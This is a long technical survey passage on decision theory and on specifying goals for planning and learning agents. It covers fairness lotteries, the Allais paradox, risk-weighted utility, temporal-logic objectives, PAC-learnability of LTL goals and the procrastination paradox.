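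Machina (1989) gives a domestic version of the case in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. A mother has one indivisible treat for her daughter and her son. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it outright to either. Let q be the daughter's chance of getting the treat. If the mother assigns 10 to each child's having it, her expected utility is 10q + 10(1 − q) = 10, whatever q is. If she assigns 10 to the daughter's having it and 9 to the son's, her expected utility is 9 + q, which is highest when the daughter is certain to get the treat. Whatever numbers she assigns, expected utility is a straight line in q, so it can't rank the coin toss above both certain outcomes, as she does.

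A rule that scores the whole lottery can have such a peak. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep expected utility for individuals but replace it for society. They assume that if society is indifferent between two options, swapping their probabilities in a lottery makes no difference, so odds of ⅓ to ⅔ are as good as ⅔ to ⅓. They also assume that an even lottery between two such options is strictly better than either if the options benefit different people. Together with continuity and the requirement to respect unanimous preferences, these assumptions imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities. One such function is

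W = U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂.

If the treat is worth 1 to each child, then U₁ = q and U₂ = 1 − q, so W = 1 + q(1 − q). W is 1 if the treat is simply given to one child, about 1.22 if the children have chances of ⅓ and ⅔, and 1.25 for a fair toss. W is a distribution-level objective because the term U₁U₂ multiplies the two children's chances, and only one child gets the treat in any single history.

A defender of expected utility can reply that exactly one person ends up with the good under either policy. In 1975, Harsanyi also argued that treating artificial lotteries as morally valuable leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal take this argument seriously but still defend the preference for randomising.

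### Giving up a sure prize

The economist Maurice Allais published a different problem for expected utility in 1953. In Bradley and Stefánsson's simplified version, someone draws one of 100 tickets at random. People choose between the first two options in the table, and then between the last two.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain prize | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
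| Nearly certain prize | nothing | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| 34 winning tickets | £2,400 | £2,400 | nothing |
| 33 winning tickets | nothing | £2,500 | nothing |

In repeated experiments, people tend to take the certain prize in the first choice and the 33 winning tickets in the second. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and of £2,400 at 1, and let v be the utility of £2,500. The certain prize has an expected utility of 1 and the nearly certain one 0.33v + 0.66, so preferring the certain prize requires 0.33v to be less than 0.34. The 33 winning tickets have an expected utility of 0.33v and the 34 have 0.34, so preferring the 33 requires 0.33v to be more than 0.34. No value of v meets both requirements.

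The reason is that the two choices break the Independence axiom. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 bring the same result whichever option a person takes, so they should not affect the comparison. Without them, the two choices are identical. The fact that an average can't exceed its largest term is not the reason, since nobody here prefers a lottery to all of its outcomes.

One common explanation is regret. Someone who turns down the certain prize and draws ticket 1 wins nothing and could have had £2,400 for sure. Someone who chooses the option with 33 winning tickets and loses would probably have lost anyway, because 66 of its 67 losing tickets also lose under the other option. Suppose v is 1.05 and winning nothing after giving up a guaranteed prize has a utility of −r instead of 0. The nearly certain prize is then worth 1.0065 − 0.01r, so the person takes the certain prize if r is above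 0.65. In the second choice no prize is guaranteed, so winning nothing still has a utility of 0 and the option with 33 winning tickets remains better, at 0.3465 against 0.34.

This only works if the regret is about the guarantee. Someone might instead regret that the ticket they drew would have won under the other option. That is true of ticket 1 in both choices, so the penalty also lowers the value of the 33 winning tickets, to 0.3465 − 0.01r. That option is then better only if r is below 0.65, and the contradiction returns. So the planner's objective has to specify which kind of regret to avoid, because the two kinds lead to different choices.

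### Weighting results by their rank

The philosopher Lara Buchak explains Allais's choices by people's attitude to risk, and the theory she published in 2013 applies to the whole spread of outcomes. Arrange an option's possible results from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summed over i from 2 to n.

The formula starts with the worst result and adds each improvement multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much, r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a cautious agent, r(p) is less than p when p is between 0 and 1, so the agent gives less weight to improvements it may not get.

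For example, let r(p) = p^1.25 and let utility equal the amount of money.

| Option | Expected money | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Certain prize | £2,400 | 2,400 |
| Nearly certain prize | £2,409 | about 2,395 |
| 34 winning tickets | £816 | about 623 |
| 33 winning tickets | £825 | about 625 |

This agent makes both of the common choices because losing one percentage point of the chance of a prize matters more when the prize was certain. Reducing the chance from 100 to 99 percent lowers the prize's weight by about 0.0125, while reducing it from 34 to 33 percent lowers the weight by only about 0.0095.

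We saw earlier that a planner can replace the courier's exponential risk measure with a score for single histories. But it can't replace the risk-weighted rule this way. The weight that rule puts on a £2,400 prize depends on how likely the option's other results are, and the calculation with v shows that no utilities for amounts of money produce both choices.

Buchak's theory does not explain why the mother prefers the toss, however. The weights never exceed 1, so the improvements can't add up to more than the difference between the worst result and the best. If the mother values both results at 10, the toss is worth 10 + r(½) · 0 = 10, the same as either result. Bradley and Stefánsson count this against the theory because they regard the Allais and Diamond preferences as the same kind, in which what might have happened affects the value of what did. Buchak's defenders could answer that caution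 and fairness are different concerns and need not have the same explanation.

### Describing outcomes more finely

In a 1991 book, the philosopher John Broome replies by keeping expected utility and changing the outcomes. If fairness and regret matter to the agent, they belong in the description of what happens. "Ann received the kidney after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "the hospital gave Ann the kidney outright". Suppose it is worth 1.2 for a patient to receive the kidney after a fair toss and 1 otherwise. The toss is worth ½ · 1.2 + ½ · 1.2 = 1.2, so the hospital prefers it to an outright gift. The toss is still no better than its best outcome, but its outcomes no longer include an outright gift. Likewise, "nothing" and "nothing, after turning down a sure £2,400" are different outcomes with different utilities.

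This seems to suit an objective for histories, since a history that includes a toss already differs from one without it. But if a modeller can always add more detail, it is unclear what the axioms still rule out. In her survey of decision theory, Johanna Thoma illustrates the problem with someone who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. These preferences form a cycle, which violates Transitivity. The cycle disappears if "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" are different outcomes.

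The same method can turn any distribution-level objective into a score for single histories. It labels each history with a description of the whole lottery it came from and gives every history with that label the lottery's value, so the expected score equals that value. For the 41-minute limit, the courier's trip would score 1 if the robot's policy averages at most 41 minutes, and 0 otherwise. This reproduces the limit exactly, which no scores for unlabelled histories can do. With such labels, an agent can rank lotteries in any order and still count as maximising expected utility.

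Broome therefore counts two descriptions as different outcomes only if someone could rationally prefer one to the other. It isn't irrational to care about a fair toss, so the hospital may distinguish the two ways Ann might get the kidney. If there is no good reason to care which alternative a was compared with, the circular preferences remain circular. Broome notes that one could instead keep the finer descriptions and require the agent to be indifferent between some of them.

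The philosophers Philip Pettit and James Dreier propose other restrictions. Pettit treats two outcomes as different if they differ in a quality the agent cares about, as long as caring about that quality is more than preferring one outcome to the other. Dreier treats them as different if the agent actually has a strict preference between them in some circumstances. Thoma notes that Broome's and Pettit's rules may allow fewer distinctions than Dreier's, and the axioms rule out more when there are fewer distinctions. But under Broome's rule, someone must decide what it is rational to care about before applying the axioms. The axioms then have content, but they aren't a complete test of rationality.

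Finer descriptions also add to the impossible acts in Savage's theory. These acts arise because the theory assumes that any outcome can be paired with any state, which Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. Suppose the states are heads and tails, and one outcome is "Ann receives the kidney, and Bob would have received it if the coin had landed tails". Savage's theory must include an act that produces this outcome in both states. But if the coin lands tails, Ann receives the kidney and Bob does not, which contradicts the second half of the description.

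Savage can't avoid the problem by using coarser descriptions because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his version of Independence, the Sure Thing Principle, is plausible only if the outcomes record every way one possible result affects the value of another. Dreier has argued that such acts aren't an important problem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has a similar difficulty, because its proof uses gambles that give the best outcome any probability from 0 to 1. If the best outcome is "Ann wins a fair toss", nobody can offer it with probability 0.9.

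Broome's reply fits better with Jeffrey's theory, in which the agent has preferences only about propositions it considers possible. Jeffrey replaces Independence with a weaker axiom, Averaging, which says that if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other is true" can't be better than each of them or worse than each of them. A hospital that values a fair toss satisfies this axiom, since "the coin decides" is as good as each of the two ways it can come true.

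### Chances and counterfactuals as things people want

Bradley and Stefánsson agree that what might have happened can affect the value of an outcome, but they think that adding the word "fair" to the outcome's description leaves too much unexplained, because a theory should say why a toss makes the outcome fair. They also object that Broome needs one new property for Diamond's case and another for Allais's.

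Their solution is to add counterfactual propositions to Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey had tried to do this himself and came to expect that the problem was unsolvable. In their model, a basic possibility consists of the actual world together with a world for each supposition, which is how things would be if the supposition were true. Probabilities and utilities attach to the whole combination. Suppose the coin lands heads and Bob receives the kidney. Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish two cases:

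- Ann would have received the kidney if the coin had landed tails.
- Bob would have received it in either event.

Someone who values fairness gives the first case a higher utility than the second, say 1.2 against 1. The same applies if the coin lands tails and Ann receives the kidney, so the toss is worth 1.2 and an outright gift is worth 1, as in Broome's version. Here, though, fairness is a relation between what happened and what would have happened, rather than a separate label. Allais's preference has the same structure, since winning nothing is worse when another choice would have guaranteed a prize. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that this is only part of an explanation, because it leaves out why such facts should matter morally or psychologically.

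Broome asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. Behind this question is the view that only what actually happens matters, which Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism. Samuelson's defence of Independence rests on the same view, but Bradley and Stefánsson show that ethical actualism doesn't imply Independence by itself. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes. A person who cares only about what actually happens would still like to learn that they would find the prize if they opened the left box, because this tells them where to look.

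The example also supports a stronger claim. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, in their framework, maximising expected utility requires an agent to treat what happens as probabilistically independent of what would have happened otherwise. This is implausible, since someone who opens one box and finds it empty can infer that the other would have held the prize. They conclude that rationality doesn't require maximising expected utility. Their definition of expected utility applies to outcomes described at any level of detail, whereas a follower of Savage might accept only complete descriptions. Bradley and Stefánsson respond that this restriction narrows their result but doesn't remove it, because the same independence must then hold for the complete descriptions.

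In the later paper *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson treat chances, meaning objective probabilities rather than degrees of belief, as valuable in themselves. They suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good. If having the good is worth 1 and a 50% chance of it is worth 0.6, tossing a fair coin to decide which of two people gets it gives them 0.6 each, a total of 1.2, while giving it outright to one of them yields a total of 1. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to include these chances in the outcomes or to give up the principle that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state.

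The two proposals can conflict. Suppose a nurse tossed the coin an hour ago and covered it before anyone saw it. The result is already fixed, so neither patient now has an objective chance of one half. But if the coin had landed the other way, the other patient would have received the kidney. Anyone who thinks this procedure is fair should rely on the counterfactual or specify when the chances have to be equal.

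### What the designer has to decide

The designer of a planner can put these concerns either into the description of a history or into the rule that combines histories. To include fairness in the first way, a hospital might have its program add 0.2 to the score of any history in which it tosses a coin before allocating a kidney. Suppose giving the kidney to Ann is worth 1.05 and giving it to Bob is worth 1, because Ann would benefit slightly more. An honest toss is then worth ½ · 1.25 + ½ · 1.2 = 1.225, but tossing the coin and giving Ann the kidney however it lands is worth 1.25, so the program holds a sham lottery.

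When the coin lands on Ann's side, the honest and the sham lottery can leave the same record of events. To tell them apart, the score has to depend on what the program would have done if the coin had landed the other way, which is a fact about its policy. The designer could make this part of the history by having someone bind the program to the result before the toss and scoring that commitment, or could use a rule such as W, which scores the patients' actual chances and so gives no credit for a sham toss. But a program that reapplies W after the coin lands has a reason to toss again, which raises the question of dynamic consistency.

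An objective that counts lost options needs a record of what the agent turned down. Two histories with identical actions and results may then score differently if the agent had another option in only one of them. The designer must also decide whether the loss is giving up a guarantee or missing the prize that a ticket the agent declined would have won.

It is harder to say where risk belongs in the objective, because an agent may be cautious for different reasons. If the courier's owner dislikes the ferry only because a 60-minute trip would spoil the parcel, the objective only needs to give 60-minute histories a low score. If the owner would dislike having taken the ferry even after it arrived in 20 minutes, the description of the history has to include the risk, as the philosopher Paul Weirich proposed in 1986. If the owner has no complaint about the 20-minute trip but still makes Allais's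 choices, the objective needs a rule like Buchak's. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) frames the underlying question as whether an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects help to define its ends, or whether prospects matter only for the outcomes they may lead to.

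## How is a goal about a whole future written in logic, and can it be learned?

After deciding what a history should record, a designer has to write the objective in a form that a program can check. Temporal logic is a common notation for this, combining statements about a single moment, such as "the robot is at its base", with operators for time. Computer scientists first used it to verify that programs behave correctly, and now also use it to set goals for planners and for agents that learn by trial and error.

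### Formulas about one history

A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a single history, modeled as an endless sequence of steps.

| Formula | True of a history if |
|---|---|
| X base ("next") | the robot is at its base at the next step |
| F base ("eventually") | the robot is at its base now or at some later step |
| G dry ("always") | the parcel is dry at every step |
| dry U delivered ("until") | the robot delivers the parcel at some step, and the parcel stays dry until then |
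| G F base | the robot is at its base again and again, without end |
| F G base | the robot reaches its base at some step and never leaves it afterwards |

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write three standard control exercises as LTL formulas. Balancing a pole on a cart is `G up`, driving a car to the top of a hill is `F goal`, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is `F G up`.

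Like the courier's 45-minute deadline, an LTL goal is a history-level objective that is either met or not, so a policy's expected score is the probability that the formula is true. If each step lasts a minute, the deadline is the formula "the robot is at the door now, or at the next step, or at the step after that", and so on for 45 steps.

### Formulas about the tree

"The robot returns to base" and "the robot can always return to base" are different requirements, and neither implies the other. Suppose a robot carries a parcel across a tidal sandbank and comes home before the water rises. F base is true of that history, but the robot was not always able to return, because the tide could have come in early and trapped it. A second robot works on dry land and always has an open road to its base, so it can always return, but it goes from one delivery to the next forever and never does.

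Branching-time logic can express the difference because it adds quantifiers over histories. In computation tree logic, the best-known version, A means "on every history that continues from here" and E means "on some history that continues from here". "The robot can always return to base" is AG EF base: on every history, at every step, some continuation reaches the base. (The tree is a model of what the planner counts as possible. Whether time itself branches is a separate question for philosophers.)

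No LTL formula can express that a robot can always return home, even if the designer requires the formula to hold for every possible history. Suppose one robot at a lighthouse can stay or drive home at each step, while the road home has washed away for a second robot, so it can only stay. Staying for ever is a possible history for the first robot and the only possible history for the second. Any LTL formula that is true of all the first robot's histories is therefore true of all the second robot's histories too, even though only the first robot can always return home.

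The designer also has to choose whether to evaluate the formula on the tree of histories that the policy can produce or on the larger tree of everything the robot could do. If the robot with the open road follows a policy of staying, EF base is false in the first tree, which contains only the history where it stays, and true in the second. Someone who wants to keep an option open usually means the larger tree.

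Probabilistic branching-time logic replaces A and E with probabilities. P≥0.99(F base) is true at a point if the robot returns to base from there with probability at least 0.99. This can be true when the robot sets out even if one trip in a hundred ends in a pit with no exit. To rule out plans that risk the pit, a designer can require P≥0.9(F base) at every point the robot might reach, because the formula is false inside the pit.

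### Conditions on sets of histories

A hyperproperty is a condition on a set of histories. The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term in 2008. Suppose the courier sometimes carries medicine, and its owner doesn't want people in the street to know when. Then every possible history with medicine must have a counterpart that looks the same from the street but has something else in the parcel. We can't tell from a single history whether this rule is broken, because it is broken when a history with medicine has no such counterpart.

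Similarly, the hospital's sham lottery can leave the same record as an honest one. The two differ as sets of histories, because only the honest lottery includes a history in which Bob receives the kidney.

"Can always return" is a hyperproperty if each history records the complete state of the world. For every history in the set and every step in it, the set must contain a history that is identical up to that step and later reaches the base. Here too, the set has to include the histories the robot could produce, not only those its policy will produce.

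### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

A planner with an LTL goal but no probabilities has to decide how many of the possible histories must satisfy the goal. The three standards from *The Planning Spectrum* set different requirements for the same goal. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) defines them in temporal logic. The formulas in the table apply to the tree of histories that the plan can produce, where every history that reaches the goal stays there.

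| Plan | Condition | What the realised future will do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | EF goal | it may reach the goal |
| Strong | AF goal | it reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps |
| Strong cyclic | AG EF goal | it reaches the goal unless bad luck continues for ever |

*Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (Pereira, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) defines a strong policy as one that has an action for every state it can lead to and never visits a state twice. If it could return to a state, an unlucky run might loop forever. Because no state repeats, a strong policy in a world with 50 states reaches the goal within 49 steps.

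One can also describe both kinds of guaranteed plan as succeeding on every possible history, as *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) does. (FOND stands for "fully observable non-deterministic".) All histories count as possible for a strong plan, but only fair ones do for a strong cyclic plan. A history is fair if every action that the agent takes infinitely often in the same state has each of its outcomes infinitely often in that state. If every outcome has a fixed positive probability, the realised future is fair with probability 1, so a strong cyclic plan reaches its goal with probability 1.

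For a plain "eventually", fairness and probability lead to the same plans. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) allows any set of infinite histories as a goal, and for some of these goals the two assumptions differ. For example, a robot that keeps crossing by ferry might have the goal of making two fast crossings in a row. A history that alternates between fast and slow crossings forever is fair, because both outcomes keep occurring, but it never meets the goal. If the crossings are independent, that history has probability 0, so a planner that assumes probabilities, even unknown ones, can ignore it. A planner that assumes only fairness still has to account for it.

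### From a formula to a reward

Most learning programs need a reward at each step, whereas an LTL formula concerns a whole history. The standard way to connect them uses an automaton, a simple machine that reads the history one step at a time and keeps a record of what matters to the formula. Take the goal "visit the door and afterwards return to base", or F(door ∧ F base). Its automaton has three states:

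- 0: the robot has not yet been to the door.
- 1: the robot has been to the door but has not returned.
- 2: the robot has been to the door and returned. This is the accepting state.

The planner then combines the automaton with the MDP that models the environment. Each state of this product pairs the robot's place with the automaton's state, so the base is (base, 0) before the trip and (base, 2) after it. This distinction matters because a robot rewarded just for being at its base would collect the reward even if it never set out. The planner gives a reward of 1 when the automaton first enters state 2 and nothing at any other time, so the expected total reward is the probability that the formula is true. The modeller had to make the same kind of repair for the courier with two ferry crossings, by adding the elapsed time to the state. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward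 Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that ordinary learning algorithms work on the product because its rewards no longer depend on the past.

No single step completes a goal such as G F base, so for such goals the planner uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts a history if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For some goals, such as F G up, the automaton must also guess at some step that the pendulum will never fall again, although nothing up to that step can confirm it. In a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, all such guesses come before the part that contains the accepting states. The product turns each guess into an extra action for the agent.

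This construction turns every LTL goal into the goal of reaching a set of states. The planner finds the set of product states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then maximises the probability of reaching that set. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), the set depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities, and fast graph algorithms can find it.

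The automaton can be much larger than the formula. *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals* (2020) covers formulas about finite histories. A strong plan must make every history end and satisfy the formula. In the worst case, the time to find such a plan grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but only polynomially if the goal is just to reach a certain state.

### Why "eventually" is hard to learn

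A planner that knows the model can carry out this construction exactly, but a learner knows only the transitions it has seen. It may never see a transition with a probability of one in a billion, yet that transition affects the set of winning states as much as one with a probability of one half.

The difficulty arises for formulas that no fixed number of steps can settle. However long the robot has been away, it may still come home, so no finite observation shows that F home is false, and none shows that G dry is true. Yang and colleagues call a formula finitary if there is a number H such that the first H steps of any history decide whether the formula is true. "The parcel is dry for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but F home, G dry and G F base are not.

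They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") by reinforcement learning if and only if it is finitary. A formula is PAC-learnable if there is an algorithm that, in every environment and for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, has at least a 1 − δ probability of finding a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples must stay below a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. This bound can't depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

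The counterexample uses two small worlds. In the first, a robot waits at a quay with two bells. One bell calls a boat that takes the robot home, and the other calls a boat that takes it out to sea for good. Each ring brings the boat with probability p and otherwise has no effect. The second world is the same, except that the bells are swapped. The goal is F home. A robot that always rings the right bell gets home with probability 1 for any p > 0, and a robot that always rings the wrong one never gets home.

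Until a boat comes, the robot's observations are the same in both worlds. Whatever policy the learner then adopts, it has at most an even chance of being near-optimal in at least one of them. The chance of seeing a boat within N rings is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. From this Yang and colleagues derive the bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

A learner that may fail 10 percent of the time needs at least 161 samples when p is 0.01 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. No fixed number of samples is enough for every p. For example, after a million rings with p at one in ten million, the probability that the learner has seen a boat is less than 10 percent. The result holds even if the learner can try any action in any state without traveling there first.

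A deadline, such as requiring the robot to be home within 100 steps, removes the problem. If p is one in ten million, even a robot that picks the right bell succeeds with a probability of only about 0.00001, so picking the wrong one loses almost nothing. The difference in success probability between the policies shrinks as p shrinks, whereas under F home it remains 1.

To extend the result to all non-finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues show that each has a history for which the formula's truth can still change after any number of repetitions. For example, G dry is true of a history that stays dry for ever, but one wet step after a million dry ones makes it false. For any such formula, they label the states of two worlds like the ones with the bells so that satisfying the formula means reaching home. They also tested existing algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms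 needed more samples to reach a 90 percent chance of a near-optimal policy.

Writing the policy by hand and using samples only to check it does not avoid the problem, as Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) show in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*. Their certificates give each state a rank of zero or more that falls, on average, by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the target. If a boat sails home from the quay each morning with probability ¼, the quay can have rank 4 and home rank 0, because the average rank after one morning is ¾ · 4 = 3. Such a certificate proves that the robot gets home with probability 1. But until someone has seen the boat sail, the observations also fit a world in which it never sails, and no certificate exists for that world. Akshay and colleagues prove that no sample size based only on the numbers of states and actions and the permitted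 failure rate is enough to find a certificate, or even to check one.

### Goals and assumptions that escape the result

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) extends the positive half of the theorem from true-or-false formulas to numerical scores. A score is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous score is PAC-learnable, but some learnable scores are not uniformly continuous.

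Discounted reward meets the condition. It multiplies a reward that comes k steps from now by γᵏ, for some discount factor γ below 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, everything after step 917 adds less than 0.01 to the total. F home does not meet the condition, because two histories can be identical for a million steps and still score differently. One scores 1 because it reaches home later, and the other scores 0 because it never does.

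The designer can also keep "eventually" and assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 0.01, 459 rings of one bell will bring a boat with a probability of at least 99 percent. Akshay and colleagues use this assumption to restore their certificates. The learner estimates the transition probabilities, calculates the average time to the target from each state, and uses these times as ranks. If the estimates are accurate enough, the certificate is valid in the real environment. In their experiments, the certificate often remained valid even when the estimates were less accurate than the proof requires.

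Such a minimum is plausible for a board game or a simulator, where someone has written down the probabilities. It is harder to justify for a harbour, because an event nobody has seen may be impossible or just rare.

### What recent work does instead

Many systems discount the reward for reaching the accepting state, so that arriving at step k earns γᵏ instead of 1. This rewards the robot for arriving sooner, which the formula does not require. Suppose a safe road always reaches the base after 20 steps, while a short cut gets there after 2 steps with probability 0.8 and otherwise never does. The safe road is better under F base because it is more likely to reach the base. With γ = 0.9, however, the safe road is worth about 0.12 and the short cut about 0.65. The safe road wins only if γ is above about 0.988, and this threshold rises if the safe road is longer. As Palasamudram and colleagues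 report, Alur and others proved in 2022 that no general translation from reachability into discounted reward preserves the best policies, or even near-optimal ones.

Kazemi and colleagues give further reasons not to discount when an agent has a single, uninterrupted life instead of many short episodes. Discounting favours the near future, and a factor close to 1 makes learning slow and unstable, so they use the long-run average reward per step. Their method applies to absolute liveness goals, which no finite beginning can spoil, such as G F base. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, apart from states that it leaves for good whatever it does. The automaton can break this condition because a record such as "the robot has been to the door" may never reset. They construct rewards that restore the condition. Their method reliably converged to optimal policies in tests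 where earlier methods failed. It can also optimise for a second aim, such as low running costs, among the policies that are best for the formula.

These conditions exclude some ordinary goals. G dry is not an absolute liveness goal, because one wet step violates it. Kazemi and colleagues note that putting F in front of any satisfiable formula produces an absolute liveness goal. But F G dry only means that the parcel is always dry from some time on, so it can get wet any number of times before then. The requirement on the environment also excludes environments with pits or sinking boats, which are often the designer's main concern.

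Palasamudram and colleagues keep the original reachability goal but give up the fixed number of samples. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 1/2ᵏ, and it aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. The assumption eventually becomes true, and from then on each stage has a PAC guarantee. Only finitely many policies pick one fixed action per state, so the best of them are separated from the rest by some minimum gap. Once 1/2ᵏ is below that gap, any such policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best must be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage the algorithm produces only optimal policies. But that stage depends on the probability of the rarest transition and on the gap, which are both unknown, so the algorithm cannot detect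 when it has reached it.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds a counter of accepting states to the product and bases the agent's reward on that counter. Because the designer knows the automaton, the method can also work out how each real step would have counted from other automaton states and use the results as imagined experience.

Other researchers train one policy to follow many formulas, including some not used in training. DeepLTL, a 2025 method by Jackermeier and Abate described in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), represents a formula as a sequence of conditions to reach and conditions to avoid. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) give the policy logical formulas taken from the automaton so that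 it can take future subgoals into account. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) build only the parts of the automaton that the agent needs, as it needs them, which makes longer formulas practical.

For one group of four formulas in a simulated test world, *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) reports an average success rate of 95 percent for its own method and 9 percent for DeepLTL. But a success rate in one environment doesn't bound the failure rate in another, and the theorem of Yang and colleagues rules out a PAC guarantee for any of these methods when the formula is not finitary and the environment is unrestricted.

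### The button that can always wait

Goals that use "eventually" are also a problem for an agent that knows its environment perfectly. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) gives the procrastination paradox as an example. An agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. It can press on any day, so if it expects to press tomorrow, it loses nothing by waiting. If it reasons this way every day, it never presses and gets −10.

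Waiting looks harmless each day because the agent assumes it will act well later. Planners commonly calculate the value V of a state as the value of its best action. Before the agent has pressed, this gives V = max(10, V), where 10 is the value of pressing and V is the value of waiting. The correct value, 10, satisfies the equation, but it makes waiting look as good as pressing. Palasamudram and colleagues face the same problem whenever an agent can go round a loop without reaching its target. The optimistic estimate for each state in the loop depends on the estimate for the next, so none of the estimates falls. Their algorithm merges the loop into one state and makes the agent choose among the actions that leave it, and for the button the only such action is pressing.

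Demski argues against a broader view, that a rational agent has a computable utility function over complete physical worlds. A function is computable in this sense if a program can read the description of a world and output its utility to any desired accuracy. The program must stop after finitely many steps, so it reads only finitely many days of the history, and later days can change the result only slightly. The button's utility is not computable in this sense. A program can output 10 once it finds the day of the press, but in a world where the agent never presses the button, the program searches forever. Anyone who accepts the view must therefore reject the button preference as illegitimate, and Demski prefers to reject the view instead.

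He proposes Bolker's version of Jeffrey's theory, which needs no utility for complete worlds. The agent only has to hold and update a probability that it will ever press. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 · (½)ⁿ for pressing on day n and 0.1 for never pressing. Its expected utility is 8 at the start and falls to 6.4 after one day without a press, 0.6 after three and −5.6 after five. Pressing now is worth 10 for certain, so the agent presses at once.

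Demski doesn't claim that this solves the paradox. If waiting brings some benefit, an agent may put off pressing forever while believing every day that it will press eventually. He finds that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that an agent can't yet prove, does not rule this out. The agent's beliefs are coherent at every stage, though the people who built it might strongly object to its behaviour.

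In a review beneath Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. She thinks researchers should understand the computable ones thoroughly before generalising. She also argues that Jeffrey's theory does not make the button easier to handle. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random at the start, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. An algorithm can compute the probability of each finite stretch of this history, but not the probability that the button is ever pressed, because that is the probability that a random program halts. An agent needs that probability whether it evaluates propositions or worlds.

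In the discussion, Kosoy adds that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no optimal policy. If pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth −10, then waiting one more day to press is always better, but an agent that always waits gets the worst result. Demski answers that one could aim for a bounded loss instead of an optimum. He allows such preferences because people may have some of them, and he doesn't want a theory of rationality to exclude them in advance.

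The results on learning support Kosoy's preference for computable utilities, although they don't show that other preferences are irrational. Yang and colleagues prove that every computable score is PAC-learnable, but that F press, the goal of ever pressing, is not. A designer who wants guaranteed learnability can replace "ever" with a date, but an agent that misses the date then has no reason to press. A discount factor gives the agent a reason to press on any later day too, but it also makes the agent press early even when waiting would have been worthwhile.

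## Does it matter whether one run is scored or the average of many?

The courier's average ferry time meets the 45-minute deadline, but only half of the ferry's trips do. Averaging the trip times and then applying the deadline test gives a pass, while applying the same test to each trip and then averaging the results gives a 50% pass rate.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives several kinds of reward at once, has names for the two orders. Let R be the result of one run, such as the amounts of several goods, and let u be the function that scores a result.

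- The expected scalarised return is E[u(R)]: score each run, then average the scores.
- The scalarised expected return is u(E[R]): average the results, then score the average.

E[u(R)] is the expected value of a history-level objective, while u(E[R]) is in general a distribution-level objective. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) described u(E[R]) as standard in their field. They knew of no work in the field that used E[u(R)], although they thought E[u(R)] suited many real problems better.

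### When the two criteria agree

If u is linear, it has the form u(r) = w·r + b, where w gives a weight to each part of the result. Then

E[u(R)] = E[w·R + b] = w·E[R] + b = u(E[R]),

so the order makes no difference.

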